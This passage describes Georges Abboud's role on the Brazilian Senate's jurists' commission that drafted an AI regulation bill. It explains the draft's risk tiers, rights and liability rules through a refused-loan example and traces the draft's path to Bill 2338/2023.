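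He next appears in the transcripts on 13 May 2022, as moderator of the twelfth and last hearing panel. Its subject was regulatory tools for innovation: codes of ethics, impact assessments and sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day show six speakers:

- Carlos Affonso, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro and the Institute for Technology and Society
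- Marcela Mattiuzzo, of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer studies
- Norberto Andrade, of Meta
- James Görgen, of the Ministry of the Economy
- Bruno Magrani, of Zetta, an association of financial technology companies
- Ricardo Campos, of Goethe University Frankfurt and a São Paulo law firm

The speakers agreed that the rules should depend on risk but disagreed on how to apply this. Mattiuzzo liked impact assessments because they make the developer supply information that a regulator would struggle to get, but she thought them too costly to require for every system. Andrade wanted companies to test draft rules on their own products before Congress enacted them, and described a European trial that Meta had run with ten AI firms. Magrani distrusted sandboxes because a regulator has to select the participants and everyone else must wait. He preferred the Central Bank's method,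 under which a payment company with very small volumes needs no licence and its duties increase as it grows.

Campos was the most sceptical about a general law. He cited research suggesting that the European Union's data protection regulation had driven about a third of apps out of Google's store, and he warned that a compulsory risk assessment could keep a two-person start-up from launching. He recommended regulated self-regulation and told the commission that Brazil did not have to be the first country to regulate AI. Estela Aranha, a commission member, replied that a high risk remains high whoever creates it, so small companies could get special help but not lower safety standards.

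Abboud took no side. He called the speakers, gave Görgen and Campos extra time, helped Campos with his slides and closed the session by thanking everyone for the knowledge the commission had gained. Moderators could give their own views, though. Fabrício da Mota Alves, who had moderated the panel before lunch, ended it by criticizing the Marco Civil for lacking, in his view, a body with the power to apply its penalties.

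### His share in the draft

No clause of the draft can be attributed to Abboud. Doneda, Wimmer, Bioni, Clara Iglesias Keller and Mariana Valente coordinated the five subgroups. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) record the meeting of 1 December in full. At that meeting, Mendes thanked the coordinators and then named seven other members for their part in the discussions and drafting. Abboud was not among the seven, and he did not speak.

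Mendes's omission of Abboud is weak evidence that he did little. She also left out Filipe Medon, who had worked in a subgroup with Doneda. She said that "absolutely everyone" had worked on the text and stressed that the commission had agreed on it unanimously. Abboud therefore shares responsibility for the whole draft, as do the other seventeen members.

He has published little on AI for a member of such a body. In August 2022, while the subgroups were writing, a law school in Cascavel, Paraná, hosted a seminar on the state and digital transformation. *Estado, Regulação e Transformação Digital* (Trindade, Bussinguer and Sarlet, 2023) collects the papers, including five pages by Abboud on the challenges of regulation in "the society of networks". His paper's title suggests social media more than AI, and others wrote the book's chapter on liability for AI.

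The clearest link between Abboud's own ideas and the bill is a chapter he wrote later for *Inteligência Artificial Desafios Regulatórios* (Bioni, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 37 chapters on AI regulation, many of them by former members of the commission. His twelve-page chapter 17 discusses codes of good practice and governance "in light of proceduralized law", a concept he had already applied to social networks in his chapter with Campos. The draft bill has a chapter on such codes, which encourages companies or whole industries to write them and lets the supervisory authority approve them. Abboud's choice of subject shows that this part of the bill interested him, but not that he drafted it. No interview or other article in which he assesses the bill is known.

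### One refused loan under the commission's draft

The draft applies to two kinds of business. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator uses the system for its own benefit, except for private purposes. Mendes explained that the commission did not call the operator a "user" because Brazilians would take that word to mean the consumer.

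Suppose a bus driver applies for a personal loan and a scoring system rejects his application. The lender is the operator, and the company that built the system is the provider.

Before selling an AI system, the provider must carry out a preliminary assessment of its risk tier, which for most systems means checking a list. The draft bans three uses as an excessive risk: subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, systems that exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children to the same effect, and general "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities. Police could use live facial recognition only if Congress first passed a separate federal law with detailed conditions. The longer list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment, recruitment, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. This list is closed, so a company can tell whether its system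 counts as high-risk, but the authority may update it.

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. The companies must document the system, keep automatic logs, test its reliability, manage the data to prevent discrimination, and make it technically possible to explain the results. They must also prepare an impact assessment covering the system's risks, its benefits and the measures taken against the risks, and send it to the authority. For the loan system, an obvious question would be whether the score penalises applicants for living in a poor neighbourhood, which in Brazil can amount to penalising them for being black.

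The driver's rights do not depend on the risk tier. The lender must tell him beforehand that he is dealing with an AI system. After the refusal, he may ask for an explanation, contest the result and ask for a person to take part in the decision. The right to ask for human participation went further than existing law. Brazil's data protection statute already let people request a review of fully automated credit decisions, but a presidential veto in 2019 had removed the requirement that a person conduct it.

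If he sues, he still has to prove a loss, because nobody has a right to a loan. He does not have to prove that anyone was careless, because the draft makes providers and operators of high-risk systems liable without fault, each according to its share in causing the damage. For other systems, it presumes fault and the company must disprove it. Bill 21/2020 had instead favoured a rule that victims normally have to prove fault. The civil law scholars Anderson Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland had attacked that rule on the morning of Abboud's panel. Mulholland pointed out that a victim can hardly prove a mistake inside an opaque system.

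The new liability rule would change little for the driver, though. He is a consumer, and the draft keeps the consumer code, which already makes suppliers liable without fault and lets him claim the full amount from any one of them. The rule would matter more to a small company refused a loan for working capital, because Brazilian courts do not usually treat companies that borrow for this purpose as consumers.

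The draft let the executive choose the supervisory authority. The authority would receive the impact reports and could impose penalties and authorise sandboxes.

### Did the commission copy Europe?

RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, written after the Senate took up the bill, objects that the jurists drew heavily on a model already under criticism. That model was evidently the European Union's draft AI law. Cueva had described it at the first meeting and listed its examples of unacceptable systems. Two of these, subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, became two of the three Brazilian bans. The third, social scoring, was also in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, as was the classification of credit scoring as high-risk. The two levels of liability also resemble a recommendation the European Parliament made in 2020.

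Pacheco denies the charge in his preface to the book by Bioni and colleagues, writing that Brazil avoided the trap of copying foreign models, whether Europe's long and rigid law or the brief and permissive rules of Texas. His claim is unconvincing for the risk tiers but stronger for the rights of affected people. The 2021 European proposal gave them almost none, and the EU added a right to an explanation only in its final text of 2024, well after the Brazilian commission had finished. Mendes also noted that some of the banned practices were already illegal under Brazil's consumer code.

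Most of the political resistance to the draft concerned cost. Brasil de Fato names the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the opponents. Senado Federal records one Senate amendment to delete the preliminary assessment and another to let sector regulators define high risk. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, told Congresso em Foco that the Senate should not hurry, because the law could soon be obsolete and Brazil could learn from the results in other countries.

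Defenders replied that rules reduce uncertainty and so help investment. Mendes made this point at both the first and the last meeting, and Cueva said the aim was to "regulate without suffocating". Aranha and a co-author later argued that state regulation had become urgent because leaving AI unregulated puts fundamental rights at risk. The draft exempts most systems from the heavier duties, which counters the claim that it would burden all innovation.

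It does less for a small lender. The risk tier depends on a system's purpose, not on how many people it affects, so a start-up with two hundred borrowers falls into the same tier as a national bank. Magrani had suggested the Central Bank's graduated licences to the commission as a way round this. Aranha's objection to lower standards is strong for medical devices, where one error can kill, but weaker for small loans, where the total harm depends much more on the number of customers.

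### From draft to bill

Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. On 15 August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it alongside the other AI bills, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The committee held 14 more hearings with 83 speakers, and Gomes wrote four versions. An attempt to vote on his report failed in 2024. Brasil de Fato attributes the failure to lobbying by technology companies and industry and to resistance from the right.

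The government and opposition reached a deal to end their deadlock over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some of the text, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 without a recorded vote, according to Brasil de Fato. The full Senate passed it five days later. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that the final text is still based on the jurists' draft but includes parts of seven other bills.

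The tiers and the rights of affected people survived. Three changes went to the core of the design:

- **Supervision.** The commission had proposed one authority, for the executive to choose. The Senate created a national system in which existing sector regulators oversee AI in their own fields and the ANPD coordinates them. For the refused loan, this gives the Central Bank a larger role, much as Magrani had wanted.
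- **Liability.** The Senate dropped the commission's two-level rule. Its text sends courts back to the civil code and the consumer code, and tells them to consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when they decide which regime applies.
- **Copyright.** Developers would have to disclose the protected works they use for training and pay the owners. The commission had proposed only a right to mine data. Musicians and actors came to the Senate on the day of the vote to support the new rules, as Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports.

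The change to liability is hard to reconcile with Abboud's hope that a good statute would lead to better judgments. Under the commission's rule, a judge could tell which regime to apply once the risk tier was clear. The Senate's criteria leave more open to argument in each case, although Schreiber had warned the commission that a single regime could not suit every use of AI.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee to consider it. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), in *Informação Técnica*, summarise a hearing the committee held on 16 September 2025. That hearing is the last step that can be confirmed, and it is uncertain whether the deputies had voted by December 2026. If they amend the text, it must return to the Senate.
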